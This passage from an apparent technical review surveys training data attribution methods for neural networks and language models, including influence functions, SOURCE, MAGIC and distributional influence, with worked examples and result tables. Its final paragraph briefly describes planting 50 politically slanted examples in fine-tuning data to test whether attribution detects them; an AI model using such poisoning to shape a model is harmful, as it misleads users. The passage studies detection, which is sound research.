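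Unlike Grosse and colleagues, they tested the scores by removing data, but only from fine-tuning sets. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension questions, removed 2,000, and fine-tuned it again from the same starting point, averaging over five runs. Accuracy was 57% after random removals, 43% after removing the examples that gradient similarity ranked highest, and 38% after removing those that EK-FAC ranked highest. The scores clearly identified examples that mattered, though removals based on gradient similarity, which needs no Hessian, caused most of the same drop in accuracy. A test on pre-training data would have required far more computation.

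### When keyword search finds more facts

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) introduced TrackStar, another gradient-based method for ranking pre-training passages. It corrects gradients using optimiser statistics and a Hessian approximation suited to the task, scales them to the same length, and then compares them. TrackStar did worse than BM25 at retrieving passages that state the fact in question.

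This is a failure for someone who wants a source to support a model's answer, and keyword search is the better tool for that. It is less clearly a failure at measuring influence. BM25 uses only the text, so it would give the same ranking for a fully trained model, an untrained one, or one that had never seen the passages. It can find a statement of a fact, but it can't show whether the model learned from that statement.

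The passages that state a fact may not be the ones that most influence the model's output, for several reasons. The corpus may repeat a fact so often that no single statement of it matters much, as with the line from *Anna Karenina*. A passage may state the fact in an order that does not help with the query, as in the Zorald Pfaff experiment. A model may also infer a fact from passages that never state it, for example by guessing a person's nationality from their name.

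These possibilities do not show that the model learned anything from the passages TrackStar selects. Anyone could excuse a poor retrieval method by saying that it measures influence instead. To settle this, researchers would have to remove the passages that each method ranks highest and retrain the model, as one group did in 2026 by pre-training on filtered text. They would also need to remove whole groups of passages, since deleting one of a thousand statements of a fact may have no visible effect.

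Scaling all gradients to the same length complicates the comparison further. In the influence formula, doubling the length of a document's gradient doubles its estimated effect, so a few documents with large gradients can dominate every list. Scaling prevents this, and Ruis and colleagues made a similar adjustment when they inspected their top documents. But the scaled score measures how well a document's gradient aligns with the query's, and no longer estimates how much removing the document would change the model.

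### Whether a better Hessian gives better attribution

If influence functions estimate something other than the effect of retraining, a more accurate Hessian won't necessarily bring their estimates closer to that effect. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian, trained on 1,617 images of handwritten digits. They measured the accuracy of the influence scores with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They retrained the networks on 100 random halves of the data, with 50 random seeds for each half, and calculated the rank correlation between the actual outputs and the outputs predicted from the influence scores.

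More accurate matrices consistently gave higher scores. The exact Hessian and the Gauss-Newton version did best, followed by the version with separate layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The table shows how much each of the four simplifications contributed to the total decline from the exact Hessian to K-FAC in an eight-layer network. In each cell, the first figure is the share of the matrix error and the second is the share of the drop in LDS.

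| Simplification | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% / 72% | 3% / 19% | 0% / 5% |
| Separating the layers | 7% / 13% | 13% / 26% | 8% / 47% |
| Separate layers to EK-FAC | 30% / −2% | 27% / 30% | 51% / 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% / 18% | 58% / 24% | 41% / 39% |

The paper's abstract attributes most of the error and most of the lost accuracy to the last step, in which K-FAC gets the eigenvalues wrong. The table supports this for the error after 10 and 100 epochs, but not for the lost accuracy. The last step accounted for less than half of the loss in LDS in every setting tested, including other depths and widths. The size of an error in the matrix does not determine how much it lowers LDS. Early in training, for instance, the Gauss-Newton approximation adds only 4% of the error but 72% of the loss in LDS.

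After 1,000 epochs, ignoring the connections between layers was the most harmful simplification. EK-FAC ignores them too, and Hong and colleagues found that they become much stronger in deeper networks, which is a concern for language models with dozens of layers. But they also cite theoretical work in which the connections weaken as the number of possible outputs grows, and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. That theory covers only very shallow networks before training, so it is unclear which effect is stronger at 52 billion parameters.

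Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on larger networks. Their method, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC solution and improves it with the iterative series that LiSSA uses. EK-FAC rescales the steep and flat directions so that they converge at similar rates, and the series usually settles within 200 steps instead of thousands. EK-FAC, the coarser approximation, did much worse on their convolutional network, where it needs extra assumptions. ASTRA also improved on EK-FAC in almost all their other settings, which included a fine-tuned GPT-2.

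Wang and colleagues found that flat directions are essential for good estimates. This matters for the 52-billion-parameter results because damping at a tenth of the average curvature suppresses those directions. ASTRA could recover some of what EK-FAC loses, using a few hundred extra steps per query, but it could not undo the effect of the damping. Wang and colleagues suspect that in some settings the main obstacle is now assumptions such as a single minimum, rather than the solver, which would explain why averaging over several trained networks helps. Even an exact solution would use only the gradients and curvature at the final parameters, which do not show the path training took to reach them.

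## Differentiating through the training run: MAGIC and related methods

Unrolled differentiation treats the training run as one long calculation that takes the training examples' weights as inputs and produces the final parameters. It uses the chain rule to find how those parameters change with each weight.

### Two steps of gradient descent

Suppose a model with one parameter θ starts at 0 and trains on two numbers, first 4 and then 10, with one step for each. The loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.5. If the 4 has weight w, the two steps are

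θ₁ = 0 − 0.5 · w · (0 − 4) = 2w

θ₂ = θ₁ − 0.5 · (θ₁ − 10) = 0.5 · θ₁ + 5 = w + 5

Ordinary training has w = 1 and ends at 6. Removing the 4 sets w to 0, and training ends at 5, a change of −1. The first step moved the parameter by 2, but the second step halved that difference because its gradient is smaller when the parameter starts closer to 10. The derivative of θ₂ with respect to w is 1, so unrolled differentiation predicts the change of −1 exactly.

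The ordinary influence estimate, computed at θ = 6, is (6 − 4)/2 = +1. It has the wrong sign because it approximates how the minimum moves, and dropping the 4 raises the minimum from 7 to 10. But two steps are too few to reach either minimum. In this short run, the 4 pulled the parameter up from zero, so dropping it lowers the final value.

Each later step multiplies an existing shift by 1 − ηc, where η is the learning rate and c is the curvature. The shift shrinks in steep directions as long as the steps are not too large, stays the same in flat ones, and grows where the loss curves downwards. With many parameters, the factor becomes the matrix I − ηₜHₜ, where Hₜ is the Hessian of the loss on the examples in step t's batch. The estimated effect of removing example z on the final parameters is

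Σₜ (ηₜ/B) · (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1}) · ∇L(z, θₜ)

where B is the batch size, T is the number of steps, and the sum covers the steps whose batch includes z. The matrices are the part that TracIn leaves out.

Nothing in this formula requires a single minimum or a run that has converged. As Wang and colleagues note, it can also take account of the order of the batches. But the formula still predicts along a straight line. Suppose the small model takes a third step, on the 4 again. Then

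θ₃ = θ₂ − 0.5 · w · (θ₂ − 4) = 5 + 0.5w − 0.5w²

The parameter ends at 5 whether or not the run includes the 4. But the slope at w = 1 is −0.5, so the estimate predicts that removing the 4 will raise the parameter by 0.5. The estimate is wrong because the first use of the 4 changes the parameter value at which its gradient is computed the second time.

The straight-line prediction can also miss the effect of a memorised example. In the earlier model with parameters a and b, a long enough run from zero ends at a = 0 and b = 2 if the second example has any positive weight. The run ends at a = 1 and b = 1 only if that example is removed completely. The derivative at full weight therefore approaches zero as training continues, so unrolled differentiation, like the ordinary influence function, predicts that removing the example will change almost nothing.

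### SOURCE: a few checkpoints instead of every step

Exact unrolling takes a lot of memory because it needs the parameters from every training step. As of 2024, its largest known application was to a model with 300,000 parameters. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae et al.) proposes SOURCE, an approximation that needs only a few checkpoints, six in most of the paper's experiments.

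SOURCE divides the run into segments, usually three, and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. It also treats the gradients and Hessians at different steps as statistically independent. The long product of matrices then reduces to two simple functions. For a segment of K steps with average learning rate η, a direction with curvature c has

- a survival factor of exp(−ηKc), the fraction of an earlier shift that remains at the end of the segment
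- a response of (1 − exp(−ηKc))/c, which replaces the 1/c of the influence formula for examples used in the segment.

With η = 0.1 and K = 100, the response at c = 1 is almost exactly 1, the same as 1/c. At c = 0.01 it is 9.5 instead of 100, because the run is too short to move far in such a flat direction. An influence function with damping of 1/(ηK) = 0.1 gives 9.1. With a single segment, SOURCE is therefore close to a damped influence function whose damping is set by the length of training rather than chosen by the researcher.

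The survival factor lets SOURCE handle training in several stages, such as pre-training followed by fine-tuning. SOURCE computes the shift that an example caused in the first stage and multiplies it by the survival factor of the second. With the numbers above, the second stage would erase the shift in a direction with curvature 1 and preserve 90% of it where the curvature is 0.01. An influence function cannot separate the stages, so researchers have to pool the two data sets and assume that the final parameters are a minimum for both, although the second stage may have made the model forget part of the first.

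### The linear datamodeling score

Bae and his co-authors judged SOURCE mainly by the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Hong and colleagues used to compare Hessian approximations. For each random subset of the training data, researchers predict the retrained model's output by summing the influence scores of the examples in the subset, or equivalently of those left out. They then calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs for each query and average it over many queries.

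If a method puts four subsets in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and the true order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the rank correlation is 0.8. It would still be 0.8 if every prediction were ten times too small, because it depends only on the order.

Two scores are comparable only if their tests removed the same share of the data and treated randomness the same way. Most tests of SOURCE removed half the data. The researchers retrained 5 to 100 times on each of 100 subsets, with different random choices, and averaged the outputs, so the score measures how well a method predicts the average result of a training procedure.

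SOURCE scored higher than influence functions, TracIn and TRAK (a method that replaces the network with a linear approximation around its final parameters) on almost every task. Its advantage was clearest where the influence formula's assumptions fail. In one test, the networks trained for only three epochs on data with many corrupted labels or target values. SOURCE did best, and influence functions did worse than TracIn. In another, a network learned digits rotated by four angles and then trained on a fifth. SOURCE best predicted how removing images from the first stage would affect the final model's outputs on the fifth angle.

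When the subsets left out only one example, every method's score fell sharply. This fits the earlier doubts about leave-one-out retraining as a benchmark.

### MAGIC and the single-model question

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computed the exact derivative for networks far larger than those in earlier work. It used REPLAY, an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). REPLAY calculates metagradients, which are derivatives of a trained model's output with respect to choices made before training. When those choices are the weights of the training examples, the metagradient is the influence function of the training run.

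Memory is the main obstacle. Standard software for differentiation stores the intermediate results of every operation, which would take terabytes even for a small digit classifier. REPLAY works backwards through the run one step at a time, using the parameters and optimiser state at each step. It saves only some of these states and recovers the others by training again from the nearest earlier saved one. For a run of 1,024 steps, it could store about 64 states at a time and do roughly three runs' worth of training steps. The repeated steps must reproduce the original ones exactly, so the initial parameters, data order and every other random choice have to be fixed.

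Most attribution methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average if the data were different. Ilyas and Engstrom instead define MAGIC's task as predicting how one specific model would have turned out if certain examples had been missing and every random choice had stayed the same. The model's output then depends only on the data weights, so random variation doesn't limit how accurate a prediction can be.

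MAGIC approximates retraining from a cold start, so it avoids the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps. But its version of removal is slightly artificial, because it gives the removed example a weight of zero and leaves its place in the batch empty. A developer who deleted the example and retrained would normally fill that place with another example, which would change the later batches too.

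A single model is a reasonable target when the goal is to explain an output of a model already in use. A claim that a document generally teaches models something needs an average over random seeds, and *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) goes further by predicting the whole distribution of models. *Small edits, large models* (2026), which applied MAGIC to fine-tuning documents, warns that scores from one seed can contain noise that the method's internal checks do not detect. But when the goal is to explain one particular model, that variation is part of the correct answer.

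### Why training has to be smooth

A derivative is useful for prediction only if it stays roughly constant as the example weights change. For small changes, Ilyas and Engstrom require that doubling the change in an example's weight should roughly double the change in the output. Many standard training procedures do not meet this requirement. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to ordinary training, the derivatives were often infinite and generally unhelpful.

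They therefore devised a way to measure smoothness without computing any metagradients. They trained one model on the original data, a second on slightly perturbed data, and a third on data perturbed twice as far in the same direction. The score is close to 1 if the second step moves most parameters the same way as the first, and close to −1 if it moves most of them back. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, they perturbed the pixels of 1,000 training images. Training became smoother when they widened the network, scaled down its final output or placed its normalisation layers before its nonlinear ones. The smoothest procedures came close to the best accuracy, though the most accurate ones were not always smooth.

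MAGIC's tests use training procedures adjusted in this way. For language models, Ilyas and Engstrom added a small constant to the optimiser's formula to stop the derivatives from blowing up. Their results show that the method works for smooth procedures, but the results may not hold for models trained in the standard way. A developer can avoid this problem by using a smooth procedure from the start, but that isn't possible for a model that has already been trained.

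Ilyas and Engstrom's simpler workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and begin the calculation from there. This makes the rest of the run smooth enough, but the scores leave out whatever the model learned in those first steps.

### The test with 1% of the data removed

In three experiments, Ilyas and Engstrom trained a ResNet-9 from scratch on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, on roughly 270,000 instructions and answers. For Gemma they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Both language experiments started from a fixed pre-trained model, so the scores cover only the fine-tuning data.

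The MAGIC paper removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with everything else fixed, and computed the LDS. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on ResNet-9, while earlier methods reached only 0.25. On Gemma-2B it scored 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predicted losses were also close in size to the true ones, while those from EK-FAC and TRAK were wrong by an order of magnitude or more.

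The comparison exaggerates how much of the improvement comes from better calculation. EK-FAC and TRAK do not use the order of the batches, so they cannot predict effects that depend on it, but the single-model test includes those effects in the results to be predicted. Averaging the retrained models over several seeds would have made the comparison fairer. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging perfect single-model predictions would give perfect predictions of the average, but they tested only the single-model version.

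MAGIC's scores fell as the removals grew to 20% of the data, which Ilyas and Engstrom attribute to curvature that a linear approximation leaves out. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) later tested smaller removals, using 500 queries and 300 retrained models for each share of data removed and repeating the experiment with several seeds. For a ResNet-9 trained from scratch, MAGIC scored 0.91 with 1% removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short stories, it scored above 0.99 at both levels. Fine-tuning is probably easier to predict because it starts from a trained model, as the workaround for smoothness also does.

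Ilyas and Engstrom call MAGIC "in some sense optimal among linear predictors". This holds for very small changes, where no linear predictor can do better than the tangent. For larger removals, another linear predictor might do better, just as the average slope of a curve predicts a distant point better than its slope at the start.

Random subsets are also a fairly easy test. Removing a random 1% of CIFAR-10 takes out about 50 images from each class and leaves thousands of similar ones. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, objects that many important questions concern groups of closely related examples, such as all the work of one artist, and that adding up the examples' separate effects may be much less accurate for such groups. As the regression cases showed, similar examples can mask one another. An LDS of 0.96 is strong evidence that MAGIC predicts the effect of removing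 random subsets, but it does not establish that MAGIC can predict the effect of removing all of one artist's work.

### When the formula assumes the wrong optimiser

The formula at the start of this section describes plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step is proportional to the gradient. But most language models train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second.

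Suppose two examples contribute gradients of 3 and 1 to a parameter at the first training step. Removing the second example shortens the SGD step by a quarter. With AdamW, the first step has almost exactly the same length for any gradient, so removing the example has practically no immediate effect, but it changes both running averages and therefore later steps.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived a version of the formula that tracks AdamW's running averages as well as the parameters. They trained models with AdamW and compared both formulas' predictions with the results of retraining. The table gives some of the rank correlations.

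| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.432 | 0.825 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.197 | 0.342 |
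| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The AdamW formula did better in every case. Computing the SGD formula more exactly would not have closed the gap, because that formula describes a different training procedure. The mismatch between formula and optimiser therefore threatens construct validity. MAGIC avoids this problem because it differentiates the optimiser's actual steps.

Smaller learning rates also gave higher correlations, partly because each step then stays closer to the linear approximation. But with the number of steps fixed, a smaller learning rate also changes the model less, so the easiest runs to predict are those in which the model learns least. Errors also accumulated over time. In tests on MNIST, the AdamW formula ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly if the batch was used near the end of training, and less accurately if it was used earlier.

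Some of the remaining error comes from sources other than the linear approximation. To save memory, Deng and colleagues approximated the Hessian from products of gradients. For the language models, they also kept only a few hundred randomly chosen coordinates at a time and averaged over ten such selections. The low figures for Llama, which come from runs of only 64 updates, may therefore understate what an exact derivative could achieve. Each language-model correlation is also based on only 50 training examples.

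These results cannot be compared directly with MAGIC's, because the treatment is different. Deng and colleagues compute their ground truth by skipping an example at one update and leaving the rest of the run unchanged. The Llama model saw each example once, so skipping an example at that update amounts to removing it. GPT-2 trained for three epochs, so the skipped example could still influence it in the other two. The correlations are also computed over individual examples, which are harder to rank than random subsets of hundreds or thousands.

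### The cost of one pass per query

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through the training run for every query, and each pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. One pass scores every training example, so MAGIC is fast for a single query. For one CIFAR-10 image it took about 15 minutes on one GPU, and Ilyas and Engstrom found EK-FAC and TRAK 20 to 100 times slower. But EK-FAC and TRAK take about as much compute for many queries as for one, while MAGIC's compute grows in proportion to the number of queries. At five training runs per query, scoring all 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 would take as much compute as retraining the network 50,000 times, which is enough to retrain it once without each training image.

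The relative amounts of compute these methods need also depend on the model and the software. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) released the first open-source versions of MAGIC and SOURCE, in a library for transformers. According to its documentation, EK-FAC takes as much compute as one to two training runs and MAGIC as much as three to five, though EK-FAC gives lower correlations. A method that needs several training runs' worth of compute per query is infeasible for the pre-training of a frontier model.

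Chen and colleagues reduced the computation by using one pass for several queries. Differentiation is linear, so a pass can compute influence on a weighted sum of the queries' losses as easily as on a single loss. The individual scores are then hard to recover. Suppose two training examples have influences of 3 and 1 on one query and 1 and 3 on another. A pass for the sum of the two queries returns 4 and 4. The best estimate from this sum alone is 2 and 2 for each query, which preserves the average across the queries but loses the differences between them.

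The estimates improve with more passes, each for a different combination. Chen and colleagues developed two ways of choosing the combinations. MAGE minimises the total squared error in the scores, so queries with large influences count most. SPELL gives every query equal importance, which suits the LDS better. The table shows the results for 500 queries with 1% of the training data removed.

| Method | Passes | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | Language model, short stories |
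|---|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | 50 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL scores higher than random combinations do with the same number of passes, but with a tenth of MAGIC's passes it gets less than half of MAGIC's score. Choosing the combinations better could not raise the score much, because the influences on different images vary too much for 50 combinations to capture. When Chen and colleagues chose 50 combinations using the complete set of exact scores, which would save no passes in practice, the ResNet-9 result was still only 0.39.

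Gunn's proposal addresses both the computation needed for each query and the error from the linear approximation. It differentiates forwards through the training run, along random directions in the space of example weights, and computes higher derivatives as well as the first. A researcher can then choose the query and the deleted examples after training. In the three-step model above, the second derivative would be enough to correct the predicted change from 0.5 to the true value of 0.

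The precomputation requires a multiple of the resources used in ordinary training. This multiple grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as much computing and storage. Gunn proves that the error can be made arbitrarily small if training is stable, meaning that the higher terms of the expansion shrink quickly enough. In its weakest form, this assumption covers only a small, fixed number of deletions. So far, the evidence that real training satisfies it comes from a few experiments on microgpt, a very small language model. Like MAGIC's predictions, these are for one fixed initialisation and data order.

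## Training with different random seeds: influence on a distribution of models

Two training runs on the same data usually produce different models, because each starts from different random parameters and processes the examples in a different order. Comparing a run that includes an example with a run that omits it therefore measures both the example's effect and the random variation between the runs. MAGIC removes this variation by fixing every random choice, but estimating an example's general effect requires separating that effect from chance.

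Suppose the loss on a query varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing a certain example raises the average loss by 0.01. The difference in loss between one run with the example and one without it has a standard deviation of 0.14, so it has the wrong sign about 47% of the time. Averaging R runs on each side divides this standard deviation by √R. Reducing it to 0.005, half the size of the effect, takes 800 runs with the example and 800 without. An effect half as large would take four times as many runs for the same relative precision.

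Ilyas and Engstrom split a prediction's expected error in a way that makes the problem explicit. If f is the output of a retrained model and f̂ is the prediction, then

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

A better attribution method can shrink the first term, the reducible error. The second term is irreducible because it comes from the randomness of training and is the same for every method. In the example above, predicting the new average exactly gives an expected squared error of 0.01, all of it irreducible. Predicting no change after the removal gives an error of 0.0101, so a test against single runs can hardly distinguish a perfect method from one that always predicts no change.

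Using the same seeds for the two sets of runs being compared helps if the paired runs stay close enough for their random variation to cancel, but it still takes many runs. *LoRIF* (2026), which compresses gradients so that attribution works on larger models, includes a leave-one-out check on GPT-2 with 50 paired seeds. Testing 50 examples took 2,550 training runs, 50 on the full data and 50 with each example left out.

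### How noisy single examples are

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured the noise on two image sets, one with 150 training images of three digits and the other with 500 images from CIFAR-10. Both were small enough to test every pairing of a training image with a test image. They trained a small convolutional network from ten random initialisations, with and without each training image, and kept the last five checkpoints of every run. For each pair, they tested whether removing the training image changed the test image's loss by an amount distinguishable from zero.

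The effects were usually not statistically significant. The p-values averaged 0.33 for the three digits and 0.69 for CIFAR-10, while the conventional threshold for significance is 0.05. For a sample of pairs from the full MNIST collection of 60,000 images, the average was 0.76. When all the runs on the three digits shared their initial parameters and differed only in the order of the data, the average fell to 0.025, so most of the noise there came from initialisation. These averages are only a rough guide because the test seems to have been miscalibrated. A well-calibrated test should give an average p-value of about 0.5 even if no image had any effect, and the averages of 0.69 and 0.76 are well above that.

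A minority of pairs showed clear effects in every experiment with convolutional networks, but practically none did with a larger vision transformer. Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting attribution only for such low-noise pairs, but finding them takes the repeated retraining that influence functions are meant to avoid. Computing influence estimates on several models and checking how much they vary would take less compute. That variation did track the variation in the true effects, but the significant pairs differed between the estimates and the retraining results.

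They also found that none of the attribution methods they tried, including influence functions, had average scores that correlated with the average effects of retraining. Ten seeds may have been too few to tell. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, apply a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

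measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

R is the number of retrainings averaged for each training subset, and λ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance of the real differences between subsets. The table gives the highest correlation a perfect method could reach, calculated from the formula. Vary and colleagues measured the first three values of λ for models trained on random halves of the data. The last value comes from the example above, where the noise is ten times as large as the effects.

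| Model and data | λ | 1 run | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| BERT, matching questions to answers | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.995 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Hypothetical leave-one-out test | 100 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.41 |

In the last row, a perfect method would need about 430 runs per example to reach a correlation of 0.9. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues found a similar effect in a small network that predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age. The correlation between predicted and actual leave-one-out results was close to zero for individual runs. It approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of seeds, even though the original and retrained models had no seeds in common. They conclude that leave-one-out retraining still works but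 is noisy.

This weakens K and Søgaard's case for rejecting leave-one-out retraining as a gold standard. Chance probably explains some of the erratic correlations that Bae and colleagues reported from 20 deletions with cold starts. But the predictions for concrete came from a small network and used unrolled differentiation, which is usually more accurate than an influence function. Poor estimates, as well as noise, could still explain the poor results for deep image classifiers.

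Researchers can also correct for the noise instead of averaging it out. Vary and colleagues retrain at least twice on each subset, estimate the noise from the differences between those runs, and subtract it from the observed variance. With two seeds per subset, they reproduced the usual five-seed score using two to five times fewer retrainings. This improves the benchmark but doesn't change the influence estimates. Their implementation also caps the correction when the noise left after averaging is more than three times the signal, so it would not make a leave-one-out test with only a few seeds reliable.

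### Comparing two distributions

So far the aim has been to find an average effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that the variation is itself of interest. They treat training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that depends on the data, and define an example's influence as the difference between the distributions of an output with and without the example. They compare three ways of measuring that difference:

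- Mean influence is the difference between the two averages.
- Variance influence is the increase in variance when the example is removed.
- Wasserstein influence is the distance the outputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. With equal numbers of runs, one can sort both sets of outputs, pair them in order, and take the root mean square of the gaps.

Suppose two training runs on the full data give outputs of 4 and 6. Without example A they give 5 and 7, and without example B they give 1 and 9. Removing A raises the mean by 1 and does not change the variance. Removing B keeps the mean at 5 but raises the variance from 1 to 16. The Wasserstein influence is 1 for A and 3 for B, so B is more influential by that measure, although its mean influence is zero.

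The same thing happened in a one-dimensional regression. Removing the training point x₃₀ changed the average prediction at a test input the most. Removing x₃₁ changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between runs, and x₃₁ had the largest Wasserstein influence. A ranking by mean influence would not have reflected this effect on the variation between runs.

To predict a new distribution without retraining, Mlodozeniec and colleagues train several models on all the data and apply the estimated parameter shift to each one. On the concrete data, they used unrolled differentiation to predict the effect of removing a fixed group of examples. The predicted outputs were closer to those of retrained models than the original outputs were, in both mean and Wasserstein distance. This is a modest standard, since it only requires doing better than predicting no change.

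On handwritten digits, they used influence functions to find training images whose removal would reduce the variance of an output while hardly changing its mean, and retraining confirmed the prediction. A developer could remove such images to make training more repeatable. But when they created 20 subsets by removing a random tenth of the data each time, and trained 50 models on each subset, influence functions failed to capture the changes in variance and only unrolled differentiation succeeded.

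In those tests, the rankings of subsets by mean influence and by variance influence shared 8% of their top tenth for concrete and 11% for digits, about what two unrelated rankings would share. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because a variance estimated from 50 runs has a standard error of about 20%, which could easily exceed the effect of removing a tenth of the data. The mean and Wasserstein rankings shared about half of their top tenth.

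The choice of influence measure depends on the decision. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) imagine two suspect training examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and has no effect in the others. The two examples have the same mean influence, but a developer who will retrain once should remove the first, while one who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

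### A limit theorem without a convex loss

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that influence functions can arise from ordinary training on a loss with many minima. As in unrolled differentiation, they follow the response r, the derivative of the parameters with respect to a reduction in one example's weight, from step to step. On average, a step of stochastic gradient descent with learning rate η changes it to

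(I − ηH) · r + η · ∇L(z)

Once the parameters settle at a minimum, H and ∇L(z) stop changing. The response r then stops changing when H · r = ∇L(z), which is the influence formula.

In a direction with curvature 2, a gradient of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the response goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244, and approaches 0.5, the gradient divided by the curvature. In a flat direction, the response keeps whatever value it had if the example's gradient is zero there. Otherwise it grows without limit, by 0.1 per step if the gradient is 1. The theorem therefore gives the influence formula for the curved directions plus a remainder in the flat ones. This remainder depends on the path of training and cannot be computed from the formula.

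Different seeds may end at different minima, each with its own influence estimate, so the argument does not need a single minimum. It does need other conditions:

- The gradients and the curvature are bounded and change smoothly, which excludes networks with kinks.
- The learning rate shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the steps would add up to an unlimited distance. The result describes endless training, so it excludes a constant learning rate and says nothing definite about a run that stops early.
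- The parameters and the response stay bounded, and training ends at a minimum instead of a saddle point, where the loss still curves downwards in some direction.
- At the minima, the example's gradient has no component in the flat directions.
- The curvatures that are not zero stay clear of zero. Trained networks have many curvatures close to zero, and in those directions the response takes a very long time to settle.
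- From any point near the minima, gradient descent with tiny steps reaches a minimum quickly enough.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues checked the result on the concrete data. The correlation between the predictions of unrolled differentiation and influence functions rose to about 0.9 late in training and was higher with smaller learning rates. The outputs hardly depended on the flat directions, so the missing remainder made little difference there.

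A second theorem assumes that trained parameters follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which parameters with a lower loss are more probable. In the limit where all the probability lies at the lowest loss, shifting each model by its influence estimate is the best way to approximate the new distribution after a small change in a training example's weight. The result requires that example to have the same loss at every global minimum. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent only resembles the procedure that produces a Boltzmann distribution.

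These results replace the old assumptions with weaker ones. They no longer require convexity, but training must still reach a minimum, and the linear approximation is unchanged. The limit theorem concerns the slope at full weight and does not show that this slope predicts what happens when the weight falls to zero.

In the earlier model with parameters a and b, every run trained on both examples ends at b = 2, and the influence formula and the long-run response both give the second example zero influence. Without that example, a run ends at b = 1 + (b₀ − a₀)/2, where a₀ and b₀ are the initial values. If these vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, removing the example lowers the mean of b from 2 to 1 and raises its standard deviation from 0 to about 0.7. The influence estimate is zero for every seed, so it reflects neither change.

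The theorem strengthens the case for construct validity. Bae and colleagues' analysis suggested that influence functions describe changes to a finished model. Under the theorem's conditions, the same slope also describes the effect of retraining from a cold start with the same seed and a very slightly lower weight for the example. The gap between warm and cold starts then depends on how much the weight changes.

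### Averaging over several models

The usual remedy for noisy estimates is to compute them on several models trained with different seeds and take the average. Averaging helped in Wang and colleagues' tests, and Vary and colleagues show how to calculate its benefit. Let c be the variance of the estimates between models divided by the variance of the signal they share. Going from one model to E models multiplies the correlation with retraining by about

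√((1 + c) / (1 + c/E))

With c = 1, a correlation of 0.35 would rise to 0.45 with five models and could never pass 0.5, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between models. In the example with a and b, the estimate is zero for every model, so the average is also zero. Vary and colleagues could usually estimate c from two models, and their forecasts for larger groups were within 0.01 of the measured scores, so a researcher can find out early whether more models are worth training.

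Panda and colleagues try to avoid training several models by measuring variation within a single run. At each checkpoint, their method compares the query's gradient with the gradients of two random batches, one that includes a given training example and one that does not. The example's score reflects how distinguishable the two resulting sets of values are. To test the method, they added 50 examples with a negative slant on Joe Biden to instruction data and fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B on it. Their method placed more than 60% of these examples in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with 44% for LESS, which averages gradient similarities over checkpoints. Its scores also varied much less across three training runs.

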